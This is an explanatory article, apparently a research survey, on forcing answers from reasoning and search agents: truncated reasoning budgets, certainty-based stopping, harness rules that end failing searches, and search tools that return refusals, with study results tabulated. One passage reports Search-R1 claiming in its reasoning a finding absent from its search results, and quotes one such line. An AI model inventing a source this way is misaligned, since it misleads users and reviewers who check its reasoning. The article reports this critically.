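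The designers chose these scores, so a confidence of 0.72 does not mean that 72% of such answers are right. But because the scores are multiplied, a well-organised search cannot make up for a complete lack of support.

The agent beat every method that Jonnalagedda and colleagues reran on their four benchmarks, even with its empty answers counted as wrong. On TAT-QA, which covers financial reports, it scored 74.3%, compared with 68.6% for the next best method. The researchers did not test a version without the support check, so it is unclear how many correct guesses the check discarded.

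### What "use only the evidence" can ensure

A harness can enforce some parts of an instruction to answer by withholding tools and rejecting replies longer than one line. It cannot remove what the model learned in training, which the model needs even to read the evidence. Telling the model to use only the evidence may therefore make answers from memory less common, but it cannot rule them out.

A complete ban would not make sense, because to get from "qualified in 1919" to "about 36", the model has to estimate the age at which architects qualify. The difference between reasonable inference and speculation is one of degree, and the prompt from Fang and colleagues leaves that judgment to the model.

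Benchmark scores cannot show whether the model followed the instruction to answer from the evidence collected. Li and colleagues describe their benchmark questions as designed to be unanswerable from a model's memory alone. But in Wu and colleagues' tests, Qwen-Plus answered over half of the HotpotQA questions correctly from memory, so a correct forced answer on that benchmark may come from memory rather than the search. The one-line format also leaves out the sources, so a user cannot check where the answer came from.

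A designer can test the instruction by altering the evidence. If the history page said the bridge opened in 1941 instead of 1931, an agent that had found Marlow's birth year, 1893, should answer 48. If it still answered 38, it probably relied on memory. Repeating this over many questions would show how often the model follows the evidence, but not whether it did so for a particular user.

Checking individual answers requires a separate step after the model replies, like the one Jonnalagedda and colleagues use. For a question like this one, the checker has to find support for both years and redo the subtraction. Simple text matching is not enough, because the correct answer, 38, may not appear on any page.

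## Cutting off a model's reasoning and asking for the answer

A model can use up its budget without calling any tools. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they reply, trying an approach, checking it and sometimes starting again. A special marker separates this reasoning from the reply. On a hard question, the reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so the harness may have to stop the model before it reaches a conclusion.

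### How the harness closes the reasoning

When a model reaches the token limit, the harness stops it and prompts it to answer from its unfinished reasoning. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) does this in two ways, depending on the model.

In one method, the harness inserts the end-of-reasoning marker, adds the word "Answer:" and lets the model continue. The text then looks the same as if the model had finished on its own. In the other, the harness sends a new request with reasoning switched off. The request contains the question, the partial working, a note that the working was cut off, and instructions to give a best answer with a confidence from 0 to 100, without further solving or explaining. Neither method gives the model a way to decline.

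Researchers often call this technique "budget forcing", a term from *s1*, a January 2025 paper by Muennighoff and colleagues. *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) uses the term for cutting reasoning short, but *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Nogueira, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses it for making a model think longer. In the latter version, whenever the model tries to end its reasoning early, the harness replaces the end-of-reasoning marker with "Wait" and the model continues. With this change, a 14-billion-parameter model scored about the same as before, and a 70-billion-parameter model sometimes did worse.

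Some models, including Qwen3, now come with a thinking budget that the developer can adjust.

### Accuracy at different limits

Wang and colleagues gave seven models questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, medicine and other academic subjects. They let the models reason to the end and saved the reasoning from 15,377 runs. They cut the saved reasoning at different points and asked for an answer at each one. If a run had finished by a given cutoff, they used its original answer.

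| Limit on reasoning (tokens) | Accuracy with forced answers | Cost compared with a full run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 22.2% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 38.3% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 57.7% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 88.3% |
| No cut | 76.9% | 100% |

With a limit of zero, the model answers every question from memory. A limit of 1,500 tokens saves over 60% of the cost and lowers accuracy by only about 5 points, to 71.7%. But most runs finished before reaching that limit, and the 71.7% includes their unforced answers. On the 6,500 runs that the limit cut off, the forced answers were right only 56.4% of the time.

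The forced answers had low accuracy partly because the reasoning was cut off and partly because the questions in those runs were harder. The limit cut off about 42% of the runs, so an overall loss of 5 points means a loss of roughly 12 points on those runs. If the models had finished them, they would have answered about 68% correctly, which is still well below the average for all questions.

The loss also depends on the subject. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the 1,500-token limit reduced accuracy only from 95.1% to 94.1%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reduced accuracy from 88.3% to 72.9%. On SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines and grades its questions by difficulty, the limit reduced accuracy by less than 2 points on the easy questions and by more than 15 on the hard ones.

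The same limit affects some models far more than others. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek V4 Pro's median reasoning length was 852 tokens, while Qwen3.8 Flash's was 6,089. A limit of 1,500 tokens would cut off most of Qwen's runs but fewer than half of DeepSeek's.

These benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, and a model that picks from a short list will sometimes guess right. At 56.4% accuracy, forcing an answer is better than abstaining only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 1.3 times the benefit of a right one.

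### Giving the unfinished reasoning to another model

Wang and colleagues also passed the unfinished reasoning to Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that scores a fixed list of options without writing text. Jev received the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of the reasoning. On the runs that the limit had cut short, it chose the right option 65.0% of the time, compared with 56.4% for the models that had done the reasoning.

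The shorter extract does not explain Jev's lead. When the original models received the same extract instead of their full working, their accuracy barely changed, at 57.0%. Jev was also ahead on average at every limit from 500 to 16,000 tokens. At 1,500 tokens, its lead was statistically significant for 17 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark, and it was never significantly behind.

Even without any working, Jev answered 68.0% of these questions correctly, compared with 53.4% for the reasoning models. Much of its advantage may therefore come from answers it could already give, rather than from answers in the unfinished working that the reasoning models had missed.

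Unfinished reasoning could also mislead Jev. When Jev read the first tenth of a model's reasoning, 6.2% of Jev's answers changed from wrong to right, but 3.7% changed from right to wrong. When it read the end of the completed reasoning instead, the figures were 14.4% and 5.2%. On GPQA-Diamond, the first tenth slightly lowered Jev's accuracy, while the completed reasoning raised it by 10.9 points.

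The way the harness asked for the answer may matter too. On the cut runs, Jev's lead was 6.9 points over the five models that received a new request and 12.8 points over the two whose reasoning the harness closed directly. Because the two groups contained different models, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model. A better prompt might still reduce Jev's lead.

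Jev needs a list of options, so it could not work out Edith Marlow's age unless something else first proposed candidate ages. It may also be simpler and cheaper to use a model that reasons briefly than to interrupt one that reasons at length. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, set to low reasoning effort and working alone, cost less than every combination of a reasoning model and Jev that Wang and colleagues compared it with, and it was at least as accurate in 18 of 28 comparisons.

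### Models that never finish

The case for forcing an answer is stronger when a model would otherwise never reply. Sukthanker and Cameron study ways to shrink models by storing each weight (one of the numbers a model learns in training) in about two bits instead of 16. Small models compressed this heavily often get stuck in loops. The researchers tested several versions of Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. They forced answers at different limits and compared the results with unforced runs of up to 32,000 tokens.

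| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | Forced at 1,000 tokens | Forced at 4,000 | Forced at 16,000 | Up to 32,000, not forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 74.2% | 82.4% | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| Q2_K, a published compressed version | 41.4% | 43.2% | 41.4% | 27.8% |
| One of ThinkBit's compressed versions | 40.2% | 45.8% | 37.2% | 38.8% |

The Q2_K model scored 13.6 points higher when forced to answer at 16,000 tokens than when allowed to run twice as long. The problems are not multiple choice, so lucky guesses probably explain little of the gain. Forcing an answer at 1,000 tokens worked equally well, which suggests that most of the later reasoning was wasted. The uncompressed model did benefit from longer reasoning, and forcing it to answer at 1,000 tokens lowered its score by 16 points.

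ThinkBit's version was most accurate when forced to answer at 4,000 tokens. When forced to answer at 16,000, it was less accurate than at 4,000 and slightly less accurate than when allowed to keep reasoning. The best limit therefore depends on the model, and a later cutoff does not always improve accuracy.

Some of Q2_K's gain from forced answers may come from how its tokens were selected. These runs always used the most likely next token, which can keep a model in a loop. In a separate test, Sukthanker and Cameron selected tokens with some randomness and ran each problem four times. Without forced answers, the model scored 41.9%, about the same as with forcing in the first test. Only 56% of those runs finished, so forcing answers from the rest might have raised the score further.

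Even with forcing, Q2_K failed to give a correct answer on nearly six in ten problems at the 16,000-token limit. Forcing therefore suits users who can easily check the result, for example by substituting it back into an equation.

### How confidence changes as the model reasons

A forced answer would be more useful if it came with a reliable confidence estimate. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with counterparts that do not reason at length. Each model placed its confidence in one of ten bands, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure.

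The researchers also cut the reasoning off at every tenth of its length, closed it, and asked the model for an answer and its confidence in that answer. Accuracy changed little as the reasoning went on, because the questions tested factual recall, but calibration mostly improved.

An early forced answer may be almost as accurate as a finished one while its stated confidence is much less trustworthy. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered 69.7% of questions correctly with no reasoning and 72.7% with its full reasoning. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 15.0 points without reasoning to 4.2 with it. On a harder set of questions, the gap fell from 35.9 points to 19.5.

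A real token limit could make this worse. Yoon and colleagues cut every run at the same fractions of its length, but a fixed limit would leave the longest runs with the smallest fraction of their reasoning. The longest runs are often on the hardest questions, where a user most needs the model's confidence to be accurate.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They removed the labels showing how confident scientists were in statements from United Nations climate reports, then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict whether each label was low, medium, high or very high. As the model's thinking budget rose from zero to 384 tokens, its overestimate of the scientists' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. In a similar test on cancer hazards, its overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% as the budget rose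 to 320 tokens.

The two studies measure different kinds of confidence. Lacombe and colleagues counted Gemini as overconfident if it predicted "high" for a statement that scientists had rated "medium", even if Gemini was unsure of its prediction. Yoon and colleagues compared a model's confidence in its own answer with whether that answer was correct. A model could become better at judging its own answers while still overestimating how certain climate scientists are.

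Lacombe and colleagues also tested only one model across different thinking budgets, and its accuracy did not change steadily. On the climate statements, it rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. Their study measures the effect of a larger thinking budget, so it does not show how reliable an answer is when a model is forced to give it before it finishes reasoning.

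Calibration seems to depend more on what the model does with the extra reasoning than on how long the reasoning is. When Yoon and colleagues removed the parts of R1-Distill's reasoning where it considered alternatives or changed course, its calibration gap on TriviaQA rose from 4.2 points to 16.1. Adding "Wait" to make models continue reasoning did not reliably improve calibration.

In their 2026 experiment, Wang and colleagues collected a confidence score with most of the forced answers. Their main results concern accuracy and cost, and do not show whether a user could rely on those scores.

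### Stopping when the model is certain

Instead of waiting for a limit, the harness can check whether the model already has an answer. Nogueira and colleagues did this every 1,000 tokens:

1. The harness pauses the reasoning, adds "Final Answer:" and lets the model write an answer.
2. It records the probability that the model gave to each token of that answer, and takes the lowest one as the certainty. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.70, its certainty is 0.70.
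3. If the certainty reaches a threshold, such as 0.99, the harness returns the answer. Otherwise it discards the answer and the model continues reasoning, up to 32,000 tokens.

They tested this on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American maths competition, and repeated each test with 64 random seeds. With a threshold of 0.99, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved an average of 14.0 problems, compared with 14.3 when it ran until it finished or reached the limit. Stopping early saved about 1,060 tokens per problem.

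Wang and colleagues tried a related method, in which Jev read the model's reasoning every 500 tokens and decided whether to stop it. This saved 71.3% of the cost of full runs and lost 0.58 points of accuracy. A fixed limit, chosen separately for each model and benchmark, saved 63.3% and lost 0.13 points, so most of the saving was available without any checks during the run.

Certainty can also tell the harness when to abstain. Nogueira and colleagues tested this with a score that deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. Their system abstained when certainty was below 0.99. The published scores imply these averages at 31,000 tokens, compared with a system that always answered at the full limit:

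| Model | Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Always answer | 22.2 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Abstain below 0.99 | 21.4 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek, 14 billion parameters | Always answer | 14.3 | 15.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, 14 billion parameters | Abstain below 0.99 | 14.0 | 14.8 | 1.3 |

For Phi-4, abstaining avoided almost four wrong answers and gave up less than one right answer. The DeepSeek model abstained on only about one problem in 30 and got nearly half the problems wrong.

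This seems to be because certainty kept rising after the number of right answers had levelled off. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the DeepSeek model's score fell from a best of 6.9 at 11,000 tokens to −0.8 at 31,000. The scores imply that the extra 20,000 tokens added at least two right answers but at least nine wrong ones.

This is compatible with the improvement Yoon and colleagues found, because they measured stated confidence on factual questions, while Nogueira and colleagues measured token probabilities on maths problems that the model often could not solve. A designer who uses certainty to decide when the model should abstain has to test the threshold and the token limit together, on questions like the ones users will ask. For the DeepSeek model, a threshold of 0.99 was useful at 11,000 tokens and nearly useless at 31,000.

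## A search source that keeps failing, and an agent that will not stop

In the designs covered so far, a run ends when it reaches a limit or when the harness finds the model certain enough. An agent with a broken search tool could stop sooner, because it can see that the results are useless. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven agents would do so in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. Most recognised the useless results but kept searching until the budget ran out, even when they could have answered from memory.

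### A search tool that breaks on purpose

The two-step questions came from HotpotQA. Each had its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts needed to answer it. The agent could search the collection, look up a keyword in the current paragraph, or finish with an answer. It could take at most eight actions, including the answer, but the basic prompt did not mention this limit.

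To simulate a failure, the researchers replaced a search result with a paragraph from another question's collection. They ran the questions under six patterns:

- The search works throughout.
- The search fails throughout.
- The search fails for the first one, two or three results and then recovers (three separate patterns).
- The search works for two results and fails from the third onwards.

An agent does poorly if it gives up at the first bad result when the search would have recovered, or if it keeps retrying a search that never does. The main score is the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the six patterns.

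To learn how the agent judged each result, the researchers also copied the conversation up to that point, asked the model on the copy whether the last result was useful or useless, and then discarded the copy. The agent never saw this exchange, so the question could not affect the run.

Four of the agents used the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B. Two used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The last was Search-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to use a search tool.

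### Comparing runs at the same step

An agent may answer more often after five useless results than after one because it has taken more steps, not because the results were useless. If the search fails from the start, the fifth useless result is also the fifth result overall, so an agent that always answers at its sixth action would show the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared runs at the same step. Suppose two agents working on the bridge question have each seen four results. One has judged all four useless, while the other found a page naming Edith Marlow on its second search, followed by two useless pages. If consecutive useless results make agents stop, the first agent should be more likely to answer now.

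The time-matched contrast is the share of runs that stop and answer after an unbroken series of useless results, minus the share that do so when the agent has found something useful earlier. It is positive if agents respond to the useless results, about zero if they stop at a fixed time or at the deadline, and negative if they answer more often when they have found something useful. In a simulation, an agent that always answered at its sixth action had a time-matched contrast of zero, but it scored 0.50 on a simpler measure, which wrongly suggested that it was responding to the evidence.

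A negative contrast can be reasonable, because an agent that has Marlow's name has more to base an answer on. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect of each additional useless result separately from that of earlier useful ones.

### Good judgments that do not lead to stopping

The models whose judgments the researchers recorded labeled a failing source's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. But when a search first returned one of the two relevant paragraphs, four of the models labeled the result useful 77 to 98% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time. Search-R1, however, also labeled 89% of the working results useless.

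Yet on questions where they had judged five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the time: Llama-3.1-8B on 1 of 282 questions, Qwen3-8B on 1 of 292, Qwen2.5-7B on 3 of 122, Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1 of 284. Search-R1 answered 18% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, but still used up its budget on 29 of 65 such questions.

All four open models had a negative time-matched contrast, from −0.02 to −0.11. For the three smaller ones, each additional useless result lowered the chance of answering by only 1 to 2 percentage points. In a similar comparison based on when the failures began, Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that stopped partly because of the evidence without prompting.

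The researchers asked the smaller models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them. This suggests that expecting the next search to work was not the only reason it kept going.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *From Inertia to Objectivity*. They argue that agents judge results less objectively when the search was their own. They gave models irrelevant search results and had them choose between opening a page and searching again. Models chose correctly about 15 to 30% more often when the results were presented as outside material instead of the product of their own search. But this test measures judgment through the model's next action, so it cannot separate a bad judgment from a failure to act on a good one. The results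 also came from real Google searches and could look relevant at first glance, whereas a paragraph from an unrelated question is easy to reject.

Both problems may occur in practice. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues used on-topic paragraphs that did not contain the answer, the open models called them useless less often, 76 to 97% of the time. After five such judgments, the agents still answered only 2 to 23% of questions.

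*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in the decision to call a tool at all. A model's internal activity often showed both its assessment of whether a tool was necessary and whether it would call one, but the two signals were nearly unrelated close to the point of action.

Systems whose tools work can also search needlessly. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, allowed OpenAI's o4-mini as many as 19 searches per question. Its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven searches, while it became steadily worse at declining questions that had no answer.

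### Telling the agent more

Zhang, Wan and colleagues tried adding to the prompt that time was short and that the agents were allowed to answer without evidence, in case the agents had lacked this information.

Permission to answer from memory had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but it made Qwen3-8B answer too soon. When the search would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any working result.

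Another prompt gave the same permission, stated the limit of eight actions, showed how many remained, and warned that a missing answer would count as wrong. The three smaller models then answered much more often, but when the search failed throughout, 51 to 79% of their answers came on the eighth and last action. When the researchers doubled the limit to 16, the typical answer moved to the sixteenth action. The agents made about twice as many tool calls and got no more questions right. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, typically answered on its sixth action with the shorter limit and its seventh with the longer one.

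The researchers also added a rule to the prompt telling the models to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it only partly, and the other two open models answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. The three smaller models still did not stop at five when they were shown a running count of useless results.

### Letting the harness stop the search

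The enforced rule takes the decision to stop away from the agent. After each result, the harness uses a copy of the conversation to ask whether the result was useful. After five useless results in a row, the harness removes the search actions and tells the agent to give its final answer. The researchers chose five by trying different thresholds on 100 separate questions.

| Agent | Success when the search always failed: alone | With the rule | Average over six patterns: alone | With the rule |
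|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.3% | 10.0% | 19.2% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 14.3% | 26.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 15.3% | 44.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.7% | 26.7% | 50.9% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 38.0% | 50.1% | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (100 questions) | 40.0% | 51.0% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Search-R1's average also rose, from 40.3% to 42.7%. Claude Sonnet 5's average gain was not statistically significant, but its gain on the source that always failed was significant.

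The strongest case for forcing an answer comes from Claude Haiku 4.5. The search failed throughout, and on 284 of 300 questions the model rated five results in a row useless. Forcing it to answer at that point produced 114 correct answers (40%). When it was allowed to continue, it answered only one of the 284 questions. On the other 283, a user would have waited through several more useless searches and received no answer.

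The rule's main advantage over a stated budget is that it requires fewer searches. The budget prompt gave similar or higher average success on three of the four open models, and much higher success on Qwen2.5-7B, at 32.8%. But with a limit of 16 actions and a broken search, Llama-3.1-8B made about 14 tool calls per question with the budget prompt and 5 with the rule.

For the smaller models, some of the gain came just from making the agent answer at some point. The researchers ran the same rule on random signals that marked results as useless about as often as the model did. The model's judgments beat the random signals by only 1.1 to 2.9 points.

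The rule can also stop a search too early. When the search source recovered after five failures, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%, because the rule ended the search just before the first working result. A designer would have to choose the threshold from records of how long real outages last.

Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, also had success with an outside controller. The controller tracks how much of the question the agent has covered and whether its searches still return new documents, then directs the agent to continue, change direction or stop. Across a range of agents on one benchmark, it reduced the number of searches by an average of 14 and raised accuracy by 3%.

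### How many of the forced answers were wrong

The success score does not penalise guessing, but the published figures for the four open models are detailed enough to separate wrong answers from missing ones. These are the results for 300 questions when the search failed throughout:

| Model | Alone: right | Alone: wrong | Alone: no answer | With the rule: right | With the rule: wrong | With the rule: no answer |
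|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 143 | 144 | 30 | 232 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 4 | 296 | 43 | 242 | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 6 | 292 | 46 | 238 | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8 | 26 | 266 | 80 | 214 | 6 |

For Qwen3-32B, the rule added 72 right answers and 188 wrong ones. If each right answer added one point and each wrong answer subtracted one, its score would fall from −18 to −134.

With the same penalty, Claude Haiku 4.5 would score −56 for its 114 right answers, assuming the other 170 replies were wrong. Abstaining on all 284 questions would score zero. By the break-even formula, forcing an answer is better only if a wrong answer loses less than about two thirds of the points a right one gains. In a wider test that included working and recovering searches, the three smaller models were right 15 to 17% of the time when forced to answer after five useless results. For them, the limit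 is about a fifth.

Some replies were counted as wrong because the model had copied the word "answer" from the instruction to use "finish[answer]" instead of replacing it with an actual answer. Qwen3-8B did this in 188 of its 2,100 runs under the rule. When the models got another chance, Qwen3-8B's success at answering immediately during a total failure rose from 14% to 19%, so most of its forced answers were still wrong.

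*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) gives a fuller way to score a stopping rule, which is to take the value of right answers and subtract the harm from wrong ones and the resources used. In one condition, Zhang, Wan and colleagues deducted 0.05 points per search but nothing extra for a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered nearly every question under this prompt, which was sensible given the scoring. Its average success on the 200 questions tested was 66.3%, compared with 61.1% under the enforced rule, although fixes to the answer format gave the newer runs some advantage.

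Guessing is even more attractive in the study's second task, which repeats the test on equal numbers of supported and refuted claims from FEVER. When the search failed throughout, the rule raised Qwen2.5-7B's success from 12.7% to 49.0%, close to the roughly 50% a coin toss would get.

### Why real forced answers could do worse

When the search had failed from the start, the agent had no relevant evidence, so any correct forced answer came from memory or luck. Memory helps on HotpotQA because its questions come from Wikipedia, whose content models recall well. In *GRASP* (2026), a version of Google's Gemini matched the reference answer exactly on 39.5% of HotpotQA questions with no documents at all. GPT-4o-mini scored 29.4% in *Hi-Q* (2026).

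Other questions depend much more on the search. The model in *From Crawled to Published* (2025) answered 67% of its HotpotQA questions from memory but almost none of those in BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions. If a search tool failed on questions like these, nearly every forced answer would be wrong.

The experiment also made the search fail regardless of the question, whereas real searches tend to fail on harder questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's 40% may therefore be too high for a deployed system, even one whose users ask about Wikipedia topics.

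### Choosing what happens after the stop

The experiment gives good reason to let the harness decide when to end a failing search, but much weaker reason to make the agent answer afterward. Zhang, Wan and colleagues caution that answers from memory can be out of date or wrong. They did not test a rule that ends the search and lets the agent report that it found nothing. Such a rule would cut the same searches and could prevent many of the wrong answers.

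In another version of the test, the agent also had a slower backup search that always worked, and the harness disabled the main search after five useless results. With the main search failing throughout, Qwen3-32B succeeded on 60.3% of questions, compared with 26.7% when the rule forced an answer. Qwen3-8B reached 47.7%, compared with 15.3%, and the two other small models also did better. Few real systems have a complete second copy of their sources, but these results suggest trying any other source before asking the model to guess.

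A person can also serve as the second source. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how many failed searches an agent should tolerate before asking someone for help. In its example, the agent asks at once if asking costs 1.5 units or less, after three failures if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60. The best time to stop searching depends partly on what the agent can do next, so a threshold tuned for a system that must then answer may be wrong for one that can ask a librarian.

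If no other source is available, the harness can at least let the model decline to answer. When Soudani and colleagues paused agents to see whether they could already answer, they accepted "no candidate" as a reply. A tool can also report its own failure, as in *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), so the agent doesn't have to infer it from a series of useless pages.

A designer who still wants a forced answer can use the count of useless results to label it more specifically. If every result in the run was useless, the designer can label the answer as coming from the model's memory.

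## A search tool that admits it found nothing

Most search tools cannot report that a search has failed. They rank the passages in their index by how well they match the query and return the top few, even if none contains the answer. If nothing in the index gives the architect Edith Marlow's birth year, a search for it still returns five passages. One might describe another Edith Marlow, born in 1887. An agent that mistakes her for the architect answers 44, and the search appears to have worked.

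Models often overlook that the documents they are given lack the answer to a question. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases, but they still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of these questions, depending on the model.

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran tested what agents do when the search tool returns a refusal instead of passages. The refusal is a short message reporting that the search found nothing reliable.

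### Taking the answer out of the index

The researchers used 257 questions from Natural Questions, 300 from HotpotQA and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They ran each question twice, once with the full index and once with the answer removed. To remove it, a filter deleted every passage from the articles that answer the question, about 30 in all, plus any other passage containing the answer's exact words. The tool still returned a full list of passages, so the length of the list could not reveal the deletion. The researchers scanned the 266,969 passages that agents saw in the runs without the answer and found it in none of them, so any correct answer in those runs came from memory.

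An agent could search up to eight times. After the eighth result, the harness told it to give its final answer immediately. Unlike most of the forced endings in earlier sections, this one let the agent decline, because the prompt allowed "unknown" as an answer.

The researchers compared three set-ups:

- The normal tool always returned passages.
- The normal tool came with an extra line in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads first. The line told the agent to answer "unknown" if the results did not support an answer.
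- The refusing tool returned a refusal to every search on a question without an answer in the index. The researchers knew which questions these were, so the tool did not have to work it out.

The seven agents were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Search-R1 and four Claude models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

### Which agents accept a refusal

The main test used an explained refusal. It contained a code, the sentence "No reliable results were found for this query", and a note that the index might lack the information. These are the average results on the unanswerable questions:

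| Agents | Abstained: normal tool | Abstained: extra prompt line | Abstained: explained refusal | Wrong: normal tool | Wrong: explained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Haiku 4.5 | 24.4% | 32.3% | 83.7% | 64.5% | 10.5% |
| Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 17.3% | 3.2% | 46.3% | 43.4% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | Not tested | 0.8% | 95.6% | 93.8% |

For the first group, the refusal worked far better than the prompt line. It prevented about 54 wrong answers per 100 unanswerable questions, but also prevented about 3 correct answers from memory. Qwen3-32B abstained on every HotpotQA question and on all but one from Natural Questions. Haiku 4.5 abstained on 80.3% of the HotpotQA questions but only 34.2% of those from Natural Questions.

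The refusal did not reduce accuracy on answerable questions, but only because the researchers' tool never refused a search on one, whereas a real tool would sometimes do so by mistake.

Search-R1 responded to refusals by searching more, then answered anyway. Its training rewarded only answers that matched a reference answer, so it had never been rewarded for answering "unknown". In 72% of its wrong answers after refusals, its reasoning reported a finding that was not in its search results. In one run, after four refusals and no other results, it wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." This is worse than an ordinary guess because a reader who checks the reasoning will see what looks like a source.

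Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also kept answering, but they were often right. The older Sonnet 4.6 behaved similarly on Natural Questions, abstaining on only 7.4% of questions after an explained refusal.

### Unsupported answers that are correct

None of Opus 5.5's answers to the unanswerable questions had support in the index, yet close to half were correct:

| Set-up for Opus 5.5 | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: wrong | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: wrong |
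|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tool | 41.6% | 52.9% | 41.3% | 49.7% |
| Explained refusal | 46.3% | 46.3% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| Normal tool, extra prompt line | 22.2% | 50.6% | 29.0% | 44.0% |

In the remaining runs, Opus abstained or gave no final answer. With the explained refusal on Natural Questions, it gave as many wrong answers as right ones, so by the break-even formula, answering is worthwhile if a right answer does more good than a wrong one does harm.

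The extra prompt line raised Opus's abstention rate to about 20%, but it removed more right answers than wrong ones. On Natural Questions, right answers fell by 19.4 points and wrong answers by 2.3, so the line is worth adding only if a wrong answer does more than about eight times as much harm as a right answer does good. On HotpotQA, that threshold is about two times.

A legal researcher who must cite a source might accept this loss, but someone settling a quiz question probably would not.

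So many wrong answers may have survived because the agents could see passages that seemed to support them. With the normal tool, 65% of the agents' wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage. An agent told to drop unsupported answers may therefore keep a wrong answer of this kind and instead drop a correct one from the model's memory.

*Sufficient Context*, an earlier study by Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), also found that the leading models of the time often answered correctly when the documents did not contain enough information, in 35 to 62% of cases. This remained true after the researchers removed questions the models could answer without documents, so some of the incomplete passages had probably helped.

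Chandradevan and colleagues marked answers by matching text, which can reject a correct answer that is worded differently, so they treat their wrong-answer rates as upper limits. But both question sets draw on Wikipedia, which again favours answers from memory.

### How to word a refusal

The researchers tried five messages. The table shows how often the models abstained on unanswerable questions, first averaged across Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Haiku 4.5, then for Haiku alone on Natural Questions, where wording made the most difference.

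| Message | What the agent receives | Average of three agents | Haiku 4.5 on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The usual passages | 24.4% | 15.6% |
| Soft warning | A low-confidence warning above the usual passages | 29.2% | 17.5% |
| Empty list | A result list with nothing in it | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Bare token | Only the code NULL_RESULT | 79.5% | 25.3% |
| Explanation | The code, a sentence reporting no reliable results, and a note about the index | 83.7% | 34.2% |
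| Directive | The explanation, plus advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% | 69.6% |

The directive doubled Haiku's abstention rate on Natural Questions compared with the explanation alone. On HotpotQA, it also cut Qwen3-8B's searches from about four per question after an explained refusal to fewer than two. The advice had little effect on Opus 5.5, which abstained on 5.4% and 7.3% of the two question sets.

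Telling Qwen3-8B in advance that the tool might refuse made almost no difference. A developer can therefore change the message without rewriting the tool's description, at least for this model.

The soft warning barely helped because the agent still received the passages. When a search for Marlow's birth year returns "Edith Marlow, born 1887", the agent has a specific answer, accompanied only by a warning that the passage may be irrelevant.

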